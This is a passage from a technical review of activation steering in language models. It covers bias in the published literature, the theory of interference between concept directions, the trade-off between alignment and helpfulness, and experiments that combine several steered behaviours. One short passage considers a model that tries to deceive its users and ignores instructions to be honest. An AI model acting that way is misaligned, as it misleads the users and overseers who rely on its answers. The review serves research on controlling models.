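Steering also cannot control a concept the model never learned to represent. Prompting has some of the same problems, since a model can ignore an instruction or follow it inconsistently. The listed problems are therefore reasons to test a steering vector carefully, but they do not show that another method would be more reliable.

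### Why the counts favour steering

Most comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a steering method. Of the 87 papers counted, 60 mainly aimed to improve the methods, 22 applied them to a problem, and only 3 aimed to evaluate them. Researchers who have invented a method have more reason to spend weeks choosing its layer and strength than to spend them improving the competing prompt. Wehner and colleagues warn that this biases their comparison in favour of representation engineering.

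The literature also has survivorship bias, which arises when a sample leaves out the cases that failed. An experiment that fails completely may never be published. Wehner and colleagues note that papers proposing a method rarely include concepts it could not control, and that neutral evaluations often find weaknesses that were not obvious from the original paper.

Only 35% of papers report how steering changed the model's capabilities, so readers cannot tell how much damage, if any, the methods in the other 65% did. Many papers also report only the average effect, test on inputs similar to those used to compute the vector, or compare a new method with outdated ones. All of these practices can make a method look better than it would in everyday use.

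The choice of models also limits the results. Most experiments used models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Eight of the ten most popular models were Llama models or derived from them. In 164 of 229 experiments, the model had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common last stage in turning a language model into a chatbot. Only Templeton and colleagues experimented on a proprietary, state-of-the-art model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

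Nobody has settled whether model size affects how well steering works. Wehner and colleagues found four papers that compared sizes within one model family, and none showed a clear relationship. Bartoszcze and colleagues state that representation engineering works better on larger models, but cite only one study.

### Performance, computing time and stacked interventions

Two of the nine people who wrote the other survey, including its lead author, were affiliated with Wisent AI, a company that works on representation engineering, so they had a commercial interest in the field, although they discuss its problems at length. Bartoszcze and colleagues used their own judgement, rather than a common test, to rate each technique on whether later research found it less effective, whether it makes text less fluent, and how widely its inventors tested it.

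Bartoszcze and colleagues describe prompting as a less powerful way to steer and argue that activation steering can go beyond what fine-tuning achieves. For the claim about fine-tuning, they cite two papers, one by Panickssery and colleagues and one by Turner and colleagues, each of which introduced a steering method. The bias in the individual papers thus carries over into the survey, which has no counts.

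The three main risks they name are lower performance, more computing time and problems with steerability. They report performance losses of up to 15–20% on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model holds a conversation. They cite two papers for this figure, but elsewhere they describe the methods proposed in both papers as preserving general capabilities. The loss may therefore come from a simpler intervention that those papers were trying to improve on. The figure shows that such losses can happen, but it doesn't estimate the usual loss.

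Most of the computing time goes into finding good settings, since adding a vector takes little computation. No theory predicts which layer, strength, token or number of examples will work best, so developers often have to try many combinations. Testing 10 strengths at each of 30 layers, for instance, takes 300 evaluations for one concept in one model. The number of examples in the literature ranges from a single contrastive pair to 10,000. Bartoszcze and colleagues think using more examples takes more resources and improves accuracy only slightly. Wehner and colleagues are more positive about larger samples, citing three papers in which more examples made steering more effective and one in which they did not.

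Steerability is how readily a behaviour responds to steering. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that on some datasets nearly half the inputs are anti-steerable, meaning that steering shifts the behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can overstate success, because a vector that changes which answer a model picks may not change what the model writes in open-ended answers.

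Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that interventions applied at the same time can amplify or cancel each other. Suppose one steering vector is (1,0) and a second is (0.6,0.8). Adding both moves the activation by 1.6 along the first direction, which is more than the developer intended. If the second vector is (−0.6,0.8) instead, the activation moves only 0.4 along the first direction.

The cited experiments gave mixed results. Combined vectors have interfered with each other, but in one study a model produced correctly formatted output and avoided certain words at the same time. Applying vectors at different places in the network seems to work better than merging them into one. Other methods assign each property to its own attention heads. Bartoszcze and colleagues treat the problems as solvable and set out a research agenda for making models predictable and safe. The partial successes make that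 a reasonable hope, but they don't show that combining vectors will work for every set of concepts a developer might choose.

### A direct comparison on 500 concepts

A benchmark can avoid some of these biases by testing every method on the same concepts and models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine representation engineering methods and 500 concepts, using two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting steered the models best, and fine-tuning came second.

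Representation-based methods such as difference in means did best at the separate task of detecting whether a concept is present. A direction can therefore be good for detecting a concept but less effective than prompting at producing it.

Wu and colleagues reported that prompting was the best existing way to steer. This result is more convincing because they had a steering method of their own to promote, a form of representation fine-tuning that learns a single direction. They described it as competitive at both steering and detection.

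AxBench came out after the cut-off for the systematic search and is not in the survey's list of comparisons with prompting. Adding it would have changed the count only from 18–7 to 18–8, because a benchmark with 500 concepts still counts as one paper. Wehner and colleagues discuss AxBench in their text and call the comparison thorough.

They also point out AxBench's main limitation: all 500 concepts are concrete, narrow topics that a text either contains or does not. Prompts are well suited to such topics, since a model that can write about bridges will usually do so when asked. Truthfulness is harder to request, because a model may repeat a common misconception even when told to be truthful. AxBench therefore doesn't show whether prompting would also win on behaviours like truthfulness. In the earlier literature, steering often beat fine-tuning on truthfulness but sometimes lost to prompting.

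Wehner and colleagues suggest that steering could have a particular advantage when a model is trying to deceive its users, because the model might ignore an instruction to be honest, whereas steering would act directly on its internal representations. This remains a proposal, and the failed attempt to steer deception is a reason for caution.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) challenges another AxBench result, the poor performance of sparse autoencoders, and argues that they can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9b-it, a version of the larger model trained to follow instructions, with labels from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It also includes randomly chosen examples of steered text to check for obvious flaws in the benchmark. Outperforming simple baselines would change how sparse autoencoders rank among steering methods, but it would not show that they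 outperform prompting.

### What a count of papers can establish

The counts are good evidence that steering can change behaviour. If "significant" means a 5% chance of a false positive, as it usually does in statistics, researchers would need to run about 1,660 experiments on useless methods to get 83 apparent successes. Many failures could have gone unpublished, but selective publication is unlikely to explain all the successes on the most popular concepts.

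The comparison with prompting is much more fragile. If steering and prompting were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But selective publication could easily produce that split. Suppose researchers made 36 comparisons and steering won half of them. If they published all 18 wins but left 11 of the 18 losses unpublished, the published count would be 18 to 7 in favor of steering.

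A count also weighs narrow and large wins equally and omits how results varied between inputs. Suppose one vector improves 95 replies out of 100 and makes 5 worse, while another improves 60 and makes 40 worse. Each could count as a success if it improved the average significantly, though a developer would have good reason to use the first and avoid the second.

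## Theory of why steering has side effects

The surveys list many side effects but do not explain why they occur. Part of the explanation is the overlap between concept directions.

### How overlap becomes interference

Let A and B be vectors of length 1 that stand for two concepts. The reading of an activation a on B is the product a·B. Adding A at steering strength s changes the reading to

(a + sA)·B = a·B + s(A·B)

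If vectors A and B have length 1, A·B is their cosine similarity, so steering along A with strength s shifts the reading on B by s times the cosine. At strength 8 and a cosine of 0.1, the reading on A rises by 8 and the reading on B by 0.8.

A shift of 0.8 may do little harm, but the shifts from several vectors add up. Suppose a developer steers ten concepts at once, each at strength 8, and every pair of vectors has a cosine of +0.1. Each concept's reading rises by the intended 8 plus 0.8 from each of the nine other vectors, so the total is 8 + 9 × 0.8 = 15.2, almost twice what the developer wanted. The squared length of the total added vector is 10 × 8² + 90 × 8² × 0.1 = 1,216, so its length is about 34.9, compared with 25.3 if the ten vectors were at right angles.

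Vectors can overlap equally like this when they all share a component. For example, every set of positive examples might have the same enthusiastic tone. If each of the ten vectors has a cosine of about 0.32 with the enthusiasm direction, and they are otherwise unrelated, every pair has a cosine of 0.32², or about 0.1. The total vector then moves the activation 25.3 along the enthusiasm direction, over three times the intended shift for any single concept.

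A developer who knows the cosines can partly correct for them by lowering all ten strengths from 8 to about 4.2. Each reading then rises by the intended 8, but the activation still moves about 13.3 towards enthusiasm, which the developer did not intend.

Overlaps of mixed sign do less harm. If each cosine is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the nine unintended contributions partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.8 × √9 = 2.4 in magnitude.

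### Why related concepts cause most of the trouble

Unrelated directions overlap very little in a large space. The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions is a sum of 4,096 products, each around 1/4,096 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The products mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size. A developer would need to add roughly 4,100 random vectors, each at strength 8, before the unintended shift along one vector caused by all the others was typically as large as the intended shift, but only 11 if every pair had a cosine of +0.1.

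Related concepts overlap more. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) examined features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that processes images and text. Features overlapped by about 0.15 when they represented attributes of the same kind, such as two colours, or attributes that often occur together, such as shiny and metal. That is nearly ten times the typical overlap of random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space.

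| Overlap between ten vectors, each at strength 8 | Unintended shift per concept | Length of the total vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in 4,096 dimensions | About 0.4 | About 25 |
| Cosines of 0.1 with random signs | About 2.4 | About 25 |
| Cosine of +0.1 for every pair | 7.2 | 34.9 |
| Cosine of +0.15 for every pair | 10.8 | 38.8 |

Developers often want to steer related concepts such as politeness, warmth and patience together, so the lower rows may match practice better than the first.

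This arithmetic is exact for any model at the layer where the developer adds the vectors. It doesn't predict the output, because later layers may amplify a shift, reverse it or be unaffected by it. A shift of 0.8 could also be smaller than the ordinary variation between two sentences. Developers can use the cosines to choose which pairs of concepts to check, but only experiments on behaviour can measure the interference.

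### Linear gain and quadratic cost

Steering can also harm abilities unrelated to the steered concept. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) compare how quickly this harm and the improvement in the target behaviour grow as steering gets stronger. They define alignment as the probability of a desirable response minus the probability of an undesirable one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. They conclude that alignment rises in proportion to steering strength, while helpfulness falls in proportion to the square of steering strength.

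Steering affects the target behavior and unrelated questions differently because of how a model chooses tokens. The final layer gives every possible token a score, and the differences between scores determine the probabilities. If steering raises the scores of all desirable responses relative to the undesirable ones, the odds of a desirable response keep rising as the steering gets stronger. On an unrelated question, steering raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers those of others, and these changes almost cancel when the steering is weak.

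Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and two wrong answers 0.2 each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2e^0.1 + 0.2e^−0.1) ≈ 0.5988

The loss is 0.12 percentage points. At double the strength, the two scores change by 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the loss quadruples to 0.48 points.

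Wolf and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The change in the final layer's activation has a length of λ times the steering strength r.
- For each unit of that length, the change raises the score of every desirable response relative to every undesirable one by more than a margin Δ.
- On unrelated questions, the change affects the scores of the likeliest answers at random.

From the first two assumptions, they derive a lower limit on alignment. If B₀ is the alignment without steering, the proof gives

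alignment ≥ tanh(½Δλr + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. The linear gain comes from the middle section. A model that almost always responds badly starts at the flat lower end, so it improves very little at first.

The published theorem omits the ½ that appears in its proof. The shape of the curve stays the same, but the numbers change considerably. With B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 0.5 and r = 2.5, the published version gives an alignment of at least 0.60, whereas the proof supports only 0.08.

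The third assumption, together with the first, leads to an upper limit on helpfulness. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, the limit has the form

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + k(1 − P₀)(1 + cr²))

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how loose the limit is, and c depends on λ and on how strongly steering disturbs the scores. At small strengths, the limit falls with r². At very large strengths, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls to chance, which is 25% with four options. For any one question, the formula applies only with some probability, which is one half with four options.

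Because this is an upper limit, actual helpfulness could be lower and could fall faster. The theorem shows that strong steering must eventually do damage, but it doesn't guarantee that weak steering does little. The evidence that weak steering does little damage comes from experiments and from the argument that random changes cancel.

### Choosing the best strength

If gain is linear and cost is quadratic, there is a best strength between zero and the maximum. Suppose alignment rises by 0.1 for each unit of strength and helpfulness falls by 0.02r². If the developer values a point of each equally, the net benefit is

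0.1r − 0.02r²

| Strength | Gain in alignment | Loss of helpfulness | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The best strength is 0.1/(2 × 0.02) = 2.5. For a developer who considers helpfulness twice as important, the best strength is half that, 1.25. In both cases, some steering is better than none, because at strengths near zero the loss of helpfulness is much smaller than the gain from steering.

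Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions by steering Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist responses and its chat version towards them, then ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama 2, average alignment with the steered behaviour followed an S-shaped curve and went from negative to positive by a strength of 2.5. They also steered the models with the same vectors while testing them on exam questions about law, genetics and computer science. Performance was best near zero strength and fell along a roughly parabolic curve. The Llama 2 chat model showed the same pattern on programming problems.

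These tests support the shapes of the curves better than their steepness. To match the alignment results, the researchers had to set Δλ between 0.5 and 3, but direct measurements inside the models gave only 0.1 to 0.4. They attribute the gap to estimating Δλ over the whole range of strengths, when most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower part of it. Restoring the missing ½ doubles the fitted values and widens the gap. A developer therefore can't use the theory to calculate the best strength for a new concept and has to measure both curves.

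The theory also leaves out questions related to the steered concept, where overlapping directions are most likely to cause interference. Suppose a developer steers a model towards harmlessness and a user asks how to store pesticides safely. Steering might raise the scores of both wrong answers by 0.1, for instance because both are overcautious. In the earlier example, the probability of the correct answer would then fall from 0.6 to 0.576, a loss about twenty times larger than when the changes cancelled. Doubling the strength would roughly double this loss, so the loss would grow linearly from the start and weak steering would lose its advantage.

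The assumption about desirable responses can also fail. On an anti-steerable input, the vector raises the scores of the wrong responses, so the lower limit on alignment no longer applies.

### A claimed limit on combining features

So far, each concept has had a single direction. If a concept uses several features, their directions span a subspace, such as a plane, and one cosine can't describe its overlap with another subspace. Principal angles describe this overlap. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The second is the angle between the next closest pair, where each direction is at right angles to the one already chosen from its subspace, and so on.

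For example, suppose one concept uses the plane spanned by (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0), and another uses the plane spanned by (0.8,0,0.6,0) and (0,0,0,1). The closest directions are (1,0,0,0) and (0.8,0,0.6,0), with a cosine of 0.8 and an angle of about 37°. The second principal angle is 90°. Steering the first concept along (1,0,0,0) strongly disturbs the second, but steering along (0,1,0,0) does not affect it. Averaging the four cosines between the spanning vectors gives 0.2, which does not reveal this difference.

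Zhou uses principal angles to describe the overlap between two groups of features, but focuses more on how the two groups together activate features outside them. Part of the argument involves ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one unwanted change is +1 and another is −1, their average is zero, but after ReLU they become 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Changes that would have cancelled now leave a positive remainder, which can build up as a developer combines more features.

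This mechanism is plausible, although a feature that responds only above some threshold would not respond to small changes of either sign. Variation in the overlaps makes the average remainder smaller. Zhou claims that it makes the remainder larger, but the proof contains a sign error. The remainder is proportional to the square root of the variance of the unwanted changes. If half the features have a variance of 0.5 and half have 1.5, the average square root is 0.97, compared with 1 if every feature has a variance of 1.

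The paper's main claim is that combining features has a phase transition, where gradual change turns into sudden collapse at a critical number of active features. Below that number, unwanted activity should stay small. Above it, the model should no longer be able to separate the chosen features from the rest. The critical number should be proportional to the number of dimensions, so a model with activations twice as long could combine twice as many features.

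Let γ be the number of active features per dimension and δ the total number of features per dimension. Zhou places the transition where

√γ + √(2(δ − γ) ln(1/m)) = 1

The margin m is approximately √(2π)/(e(δ − γ)). In the paper's experiment, the sparse autoencoder had 32,768 features for 4,096 dimensions, so δ was 8. For every γ between 0 and 1, the left side is then at least 5.9, so it can't equal 1 and the formula doesn't give a transition point for this model.

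To test the theory, Zhou selected about 500 features that responded to the shapes, colours, materials and sizes of objects in computer-generated images. Zhou then added random sets of these features together and measured how much of each sum fell on other features. The paper reports that this unwanted activity rose sharply, slightly earlier than for random directions. But the curve for random directions comes from the formula that has no solution at this ratio, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

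The features came from a real model, but the experiment measured unwanted activity among features, not the quality of generated text. Its results therefore can't be used to predict how many concepts a developer can combine before the text becomes incoherent. The preprint also looks unfinished, with placeholder text still in the acknowledgements. Its measurements support the idea that related features overlap more than random ones, but the phase transition remains unproven.

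### A useful direction that differs between inputs

A steering vector can also have different effects on different inputs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They assume that concepts are directions, but not that independent concepts lie at right angles. Under their hypothesis, the difference between any two activations is a mixture of many overlapping concepts, and the mixture depends on the input.

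The best steering direction for each input, called the axis, is taken to be the difference between the activation on the ordinary prompt and the activation on the same prompt plus an instruction to express the concept. A steering vector averaged over many inputs will usually point partly along the axis and partly sideways. According to the hypothesis, the sideways part can help the concept appear or hold it back, depending on which way it points around the axis. The hypothesis is named after the cylinder formed by the axis and the circles around it.

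Suppose the steering vector is (3,1,0), and the axis for one input is (1,0,0). The vector moves the activation 3 along the axis and 1 sideways, in the direction (0,1,0). For a second input, the axis is (0.8,0.6,0). The vector again moves the activation 3 along the axis and 1 sideways, but the sideways direction is now (0.6,−0.8,0). The angle between the steering vector and the axis is the same for both inputs, but steering could still work on the first and fail on the second if only the first sideways direction helps.

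Gao and colleagues argue that a developer can calculate the size of the sideways part but can't tell from the axis and the steering vector whether that part will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis when there are more concepts than dimensions. If the concept directions are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), a difference of (0.6,0.8) could be one unit of the third concept or a combination of the first two. The argument applies only to predictions from these two vectors, so a developer could still run the steered model and check its output, or find another measurement that predicts the result.

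The researchers tested several predictions of the hypothesis using 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When they reduced the sideways part of the steering vector, the text stayed coherent at higher strengths, but it also took more strength to make the concept appear. The sideways part therefore seems to contribute to both the damage and the intended effect.

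They also mapped the region around individual inputs in Gemma-2B-IT. For each input, they optimised steering vectors under 20 different length limits and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. Three directions accounted for about 95% of the variation. This is weaker evidence for a cylinder than it seems. Every search for a given input started from the same difference vector, scaled to a different length, so the vectors were likely to share a main direction from the beginning.

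A comparison with random directions is more informative. The researchers measured loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the target text. Average loss varied by 6.05 along the real axis, by 0.51 around it, and by 0.07 around a randomly chosen axis. The sideways direction seems to matter, but on average much less than how far the activation moves along the axis.

In another test, inputs with similar axes did not start to show the concept at similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034, not statistically significant). The hypothesis predicts this result, but so would any theory in which success depends on an unmeasured factor. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the hypothesis directly, because nobody knows the true concept directions. Their tests also used outputs of at most 32 tokens and did not cover long reasoning or tool use.

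If the best direction varies between inputs, a better average vector can't remove all the failures. A method that computes a new vector for each input might do better, as Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors did.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

Even a single behaviour may not have a unique steering vector. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each make a model write code.

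The 800 vectors could still share one useful direction, because vectors at right angles to each other can each have a small component along the same line. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of their cosines with that line add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors can each have a cosine of up to about 0.035. A vector with that cosine must be about 28 units long to move an activation one unit along the line. Alternatively, the model may have several internal mechanisms for writing code, or later layers may turn many different changes into the same result. The number of vectors alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

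*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) examines five traits in two real models and reports that geometrically different vectors could have equivalent effects on behaviour. Changing the prompts or the extraction method did not reveal which vector was the model's own representation of the trait. The study tested only layers near the middle of each network, so the extent of the problem may differ in other layers.

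If an activation has two numbers and later layers use only the first, the steering vectors (3,0), (3,5) and (3,−7) produce the same output, so no test of the output can distinguish them. A real model is unlikely to ignore a direction completely, but it may respond to some directions so weakly that vectors differing only along them are hard to tell apart.

According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, non-identifiability limits what steering vectors reveal about representations but doesn't stop them from changing behaviour. For example, a developer can use a vector to make a model more polite, but its success doesn't show that the model has only one politeness direction or that this vector is that direction.

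The same uncertainty affects the calculation of interference, because the formula with s and the cosine assumes that B is the direction later layers actually use for the second concept. If B is only one of many vectors that work, its cosine with A may overestimate or underestimate the real side effect. But two vectors that make a model equally polite may overlap differently with honesty, so a developer who finds several working vectors can test each one for side effects and keep the least harmful.

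## Experiments on interference between behaviours

Researchers have measured interference by steering several behaviours at once and checking whether each vector still has its usual effect. A developer who wants a chatbot to be both concise and polite needs this kind of evidence. Researchers have also steered a single behaviour and measured what happens to the others, which can show whether steering a chatbot to be concise also makes it rude.

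### Early attempts to combine vectors

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to steer five behaviours at once in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, desire for wealth, political sycophancy, and myopia (a preference for quick rewards). They computed a vector for each behaviour from about 500 two-option questions, then counted how often the steered model chose the answer that matched the behaviour. When applied individually, four of the vectors could increase or decrease the behaviour, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

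They then merged the five vectors into one by taking the sum or the mean, with and without weighting each vector by its best individual strength. They tested both adding and subtracting the merged vectors. Only myopia still changed substantially in the intended direction. Desire for wealth barely changed, and adding a merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration instead of more. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

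Steering worked better when the researchers kept the vectors separate, adding one at each of layers 11 to 15. Myopia and desire for wealth then responded about as strongly as they had to individual steering. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded more weakly and less predictably, and at small strengths agreeableness moved in the wrong direction. At a strength of 1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points. At higher strengths, the model again drifted towards giving the same answer to everything.

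The behaviour scores in this experiment came from one-token answers, which reveal little about fluency. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered longer answers from Mistral 7B towards another language, safe or unsafe content, and a formal or informal style. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability.

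Even when only one property was steered, the result depended on which tokens were steered and how strongly. In one example, the researchers asked in English for two types of desert and steered only the first token towards Italian. The model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", and then continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at strength 1 produced a sensible Italian sentence. At strength 4, the words were Italian but the sentence was nonsense, and the excess perplexity over a good Italian answer rose from 2.57 to 5.09.

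The best steering strength also differed between properties. Answers stayed fairly fluent when language steering started strong and faded as the answer went on, but even weak steering towards a formal or informal style raised perplexity a lot. A developer who combines the two therefore can't simply use the same strength for both.

### Adjusting the strength during generation

Scalena and colleagues' remedy, dynamic activation composition, sets a new steering strength for each property at every token. It measures how much adding the property's vector would change the probabilities of the next token, and steers more strongly when the change is large. For example, once the model has written part of an answer in Italian, the next word will probably be Italian anyway, so the language vector changes the probabilities little and its strength can fall.

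Scalena and colleagues report that this kept strong control over all the steered properties with little loss of fluency, for example when they steered towards safe answers in Italian. The method needs predictions with and without each vector at every token, so it takes more computation than adding fixed vectors. They tested it on one model and three kinds of property.

### Giving each concept its own layer

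Later experiments have given conflicting results on whether adding vectors at separate layers helps. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tests pairs of vectors for output language, conciseness and a safety attribute, adding each vector at the layer where it works best on its own. Language and the safety attribute, whose vectors were nearly at right angles, combined reliably. Language and conciseness combined less reliably at later layers, where their vectors had higher cosine similarity.

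*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports worse results for pairs of traits in two models. Every method of applying two vectors at once reduced trait expression by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated the other. Placing the vectors at different layers seemed to amplify both traits and make the text incoherent. The best compromise was to scale both vectors to the same length and add them at layer 20. This kept the text coherent in both models with only a moderate loss of expression, but the traits remained unbalanced.

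Injecting vectors at separate layers may cause problems because, as van der Weij and colleagues pointed out, the later vector is added to activations that the earlier one has already changed. The 2024 experiment also used one-token answers, which could have hidden the kind of incoherence that appeared in longer text.

The main drawback of using separate layers is that the developer has to find a layer and strength for each concept and then test these settings together. The largest of these three experiments combined only five behaviours.

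### Orthogonal vectors on selected tokens

If overlap causes interference, making the vectors orthogonal (at right angles) should reduce it. Suppose concept A has the vector (1,0) and concept B has the vector (0.6,0.8). Subtracting the part of B that lies along A leaves (0,0.8). Adding this new vector doesn't change the reading on A, but it raises the reading on B by only 0.64, compared with 1 for the original. If the removed part helped to produce behaviour B, removing it could weaken the steering towards B.

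*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen et al., 2025) introduces MAT-Steer, which learns one vector per attribute, keeps the vectors nearly orthogonal, and learns a gate that sets how strongly each vector applies to each token. A vector against toxicity can then act on an offensive phrase and leave the rest of the sentence almost unchanged.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) quotes MAT-Steer's results on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and social bias. Scores rose from 48–52% without steering to 58–62% with it, a gain of 8.5 to 12 percentage points on each test. The same paper tries to replicate the MAT-Steer study and reports gains of about 10 points for its own simpler methods. However, its unsteered model already scored 89% on the toxicity test, compared with 48.1% in the original study, so the results don't show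 which method is better.

Nguyen and colleagues found that MAT-Steer's lead over other methods grew as they added attributes. They attribute its gains to steering the right tokens, not just fewer of them, which makes it hard to tell how much the orthogonality contributes. MAT-Steer also requires training on examples of desirable and undesirable behaviour.

Other evidence suggests that orthogonality alone doesn't prevent interference. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bhandari and colleagues made steering vectors for personality traits orthogonal and found that the traits still interfered.

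### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

To build a conceptor, the matrix that scales activations along a concept's main directions, a researcher collects activations from texts that express the concept and computes their correlation matrix R, which records how far the activations extend along each direction. The conceptor is

C = R(R + I/p²)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, and p is a setting called the aperture. If σ is the mean square of the activations along one of R's principal directions, the conceptor multiplies that part of an activation by σ/(σ + 1/p²). With an aperture of 10, the multiplier is 0.99 when σ is 1 and 0.01 when σ is 0.0001. The conceptor therefore keeps the directions along which the concept's activations are large and shrinks the others.

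Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, describe three operations for combining conceptors:

- NOT A = I − A
- A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

The effect is easiest to see along a principal direction that both matrices share, because each matrix then simply multiplies by a single number.

| Multiplier in A | Multiplier in B | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
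|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

AND keeps a direction only if both concepts use it, and AND NOT keeps it only if the first concept uses it and the second does not. A developer can apply these operations to conceptors that have already been computed, without collecting new activations.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND and AND NOT, but not OR, on Gemma-2-2B-IT with two pairs of concepts. They wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair. Each question had four answers, one expressing both concepts, two expressing one concept each, and one neutral. In the table, overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the two concepts' subspaces. The last two columns give the average probability of the answer that steering should make more likely.

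| Pair | Overlap | Operation | Answer that should gain | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and sentiment | 0.19 | AND | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Politics and sentiment | 0.19 | Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | AND | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

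All four changes are in the right direction, but they are small and come from the best settings the researchers found for each method. For politics and sentiment, AND raised the probability of the answer that expressed both concepts but did not make the model choose it more often. This fits the theory, since AND keeps little when two concepts share few directions. In the second pair, AND NOT also lowered the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22.

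Conceptors also damaged the text less often than adding vectors did. The researchers called a setting degenerate if its answers averaged more than twice the usual length, which typically meant repetitive or incoherent text. When they blended the conceptor's output with the original activation, 13% of settings were degenerate. Replacing the activation entirely steered more effectively but raised the share to 38%.

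Adding the concept's average activation gave 58%, and adding a difference in means gave 30%. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed this difference by averaging positive and negative examples together and subtracting the average for random sentences. The usual method takes the difference between positive and negative examples, so the 30% may not apply to standard steering vectors.

Computing a conceptor took about 30 seconds per concept on the larger Gemma-2-9B-IT. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a conceptor contains about 16.8 million numbers, so it needs more memory and computation than a vector. The experiments combined only two concepts at a time, so they don't show how the operations would work on ten.

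### Steering one behaviour and testing others

In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered harmful generation, social bias or hallucination, then tested the model on the behaviours they had not targeted. The tests used 17 datasets and included ten behaviours that they never steered, such as sycophancy, moral judgement and a tendency to prolong conversations.

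They measured effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. For example, raising a score from 60% to 80% achieves half of the possible 40-point improvement. They called the change in other behaviours entanglement.

Removing a difference-in-means direction from the activations was the most effective method on average, but it also caused the most entanglement. Removing the direction and then adding back its average value on negative examples was less effective but caused notably less entanglement. Adding a direction from principal component analysis generally had little effect on either the target behaviour or other behaviours.

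Reasoning and accuracy about common misconceptions changed relatively little in most cases, but sycophancy and anthropomorphism (a model's tendency to describe itself as human) changed more. Researchers had often looked for side effects with factual and reasoning tests, which alone would have missed much of the interference.

Conditional steering applies the vector only when the activations on a prompt are similar enough to a chosen condition vector. In many cases, this greatly reduced entanglement with only a slight loss of effectiveness. However, it can't prevent side effects on prompts that trigger steering, and some of the largest improvements in hallucination disappeared. Siu and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens, so their results may not apply to long answers.

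### Side effects among 67 behaviours

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues published a much larger set of measurements. They defined 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, empathy and caution in coding, and studied them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they built a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured.

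The researchers computed the vectors by difference in means and added them all at the same layer within each model. They steered a behaviour only if its vector reliably changed that behaviour, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The other behaviours still appeared as columns, since a behaviour that can't be steered reliably can still change as a side effect of steering another.

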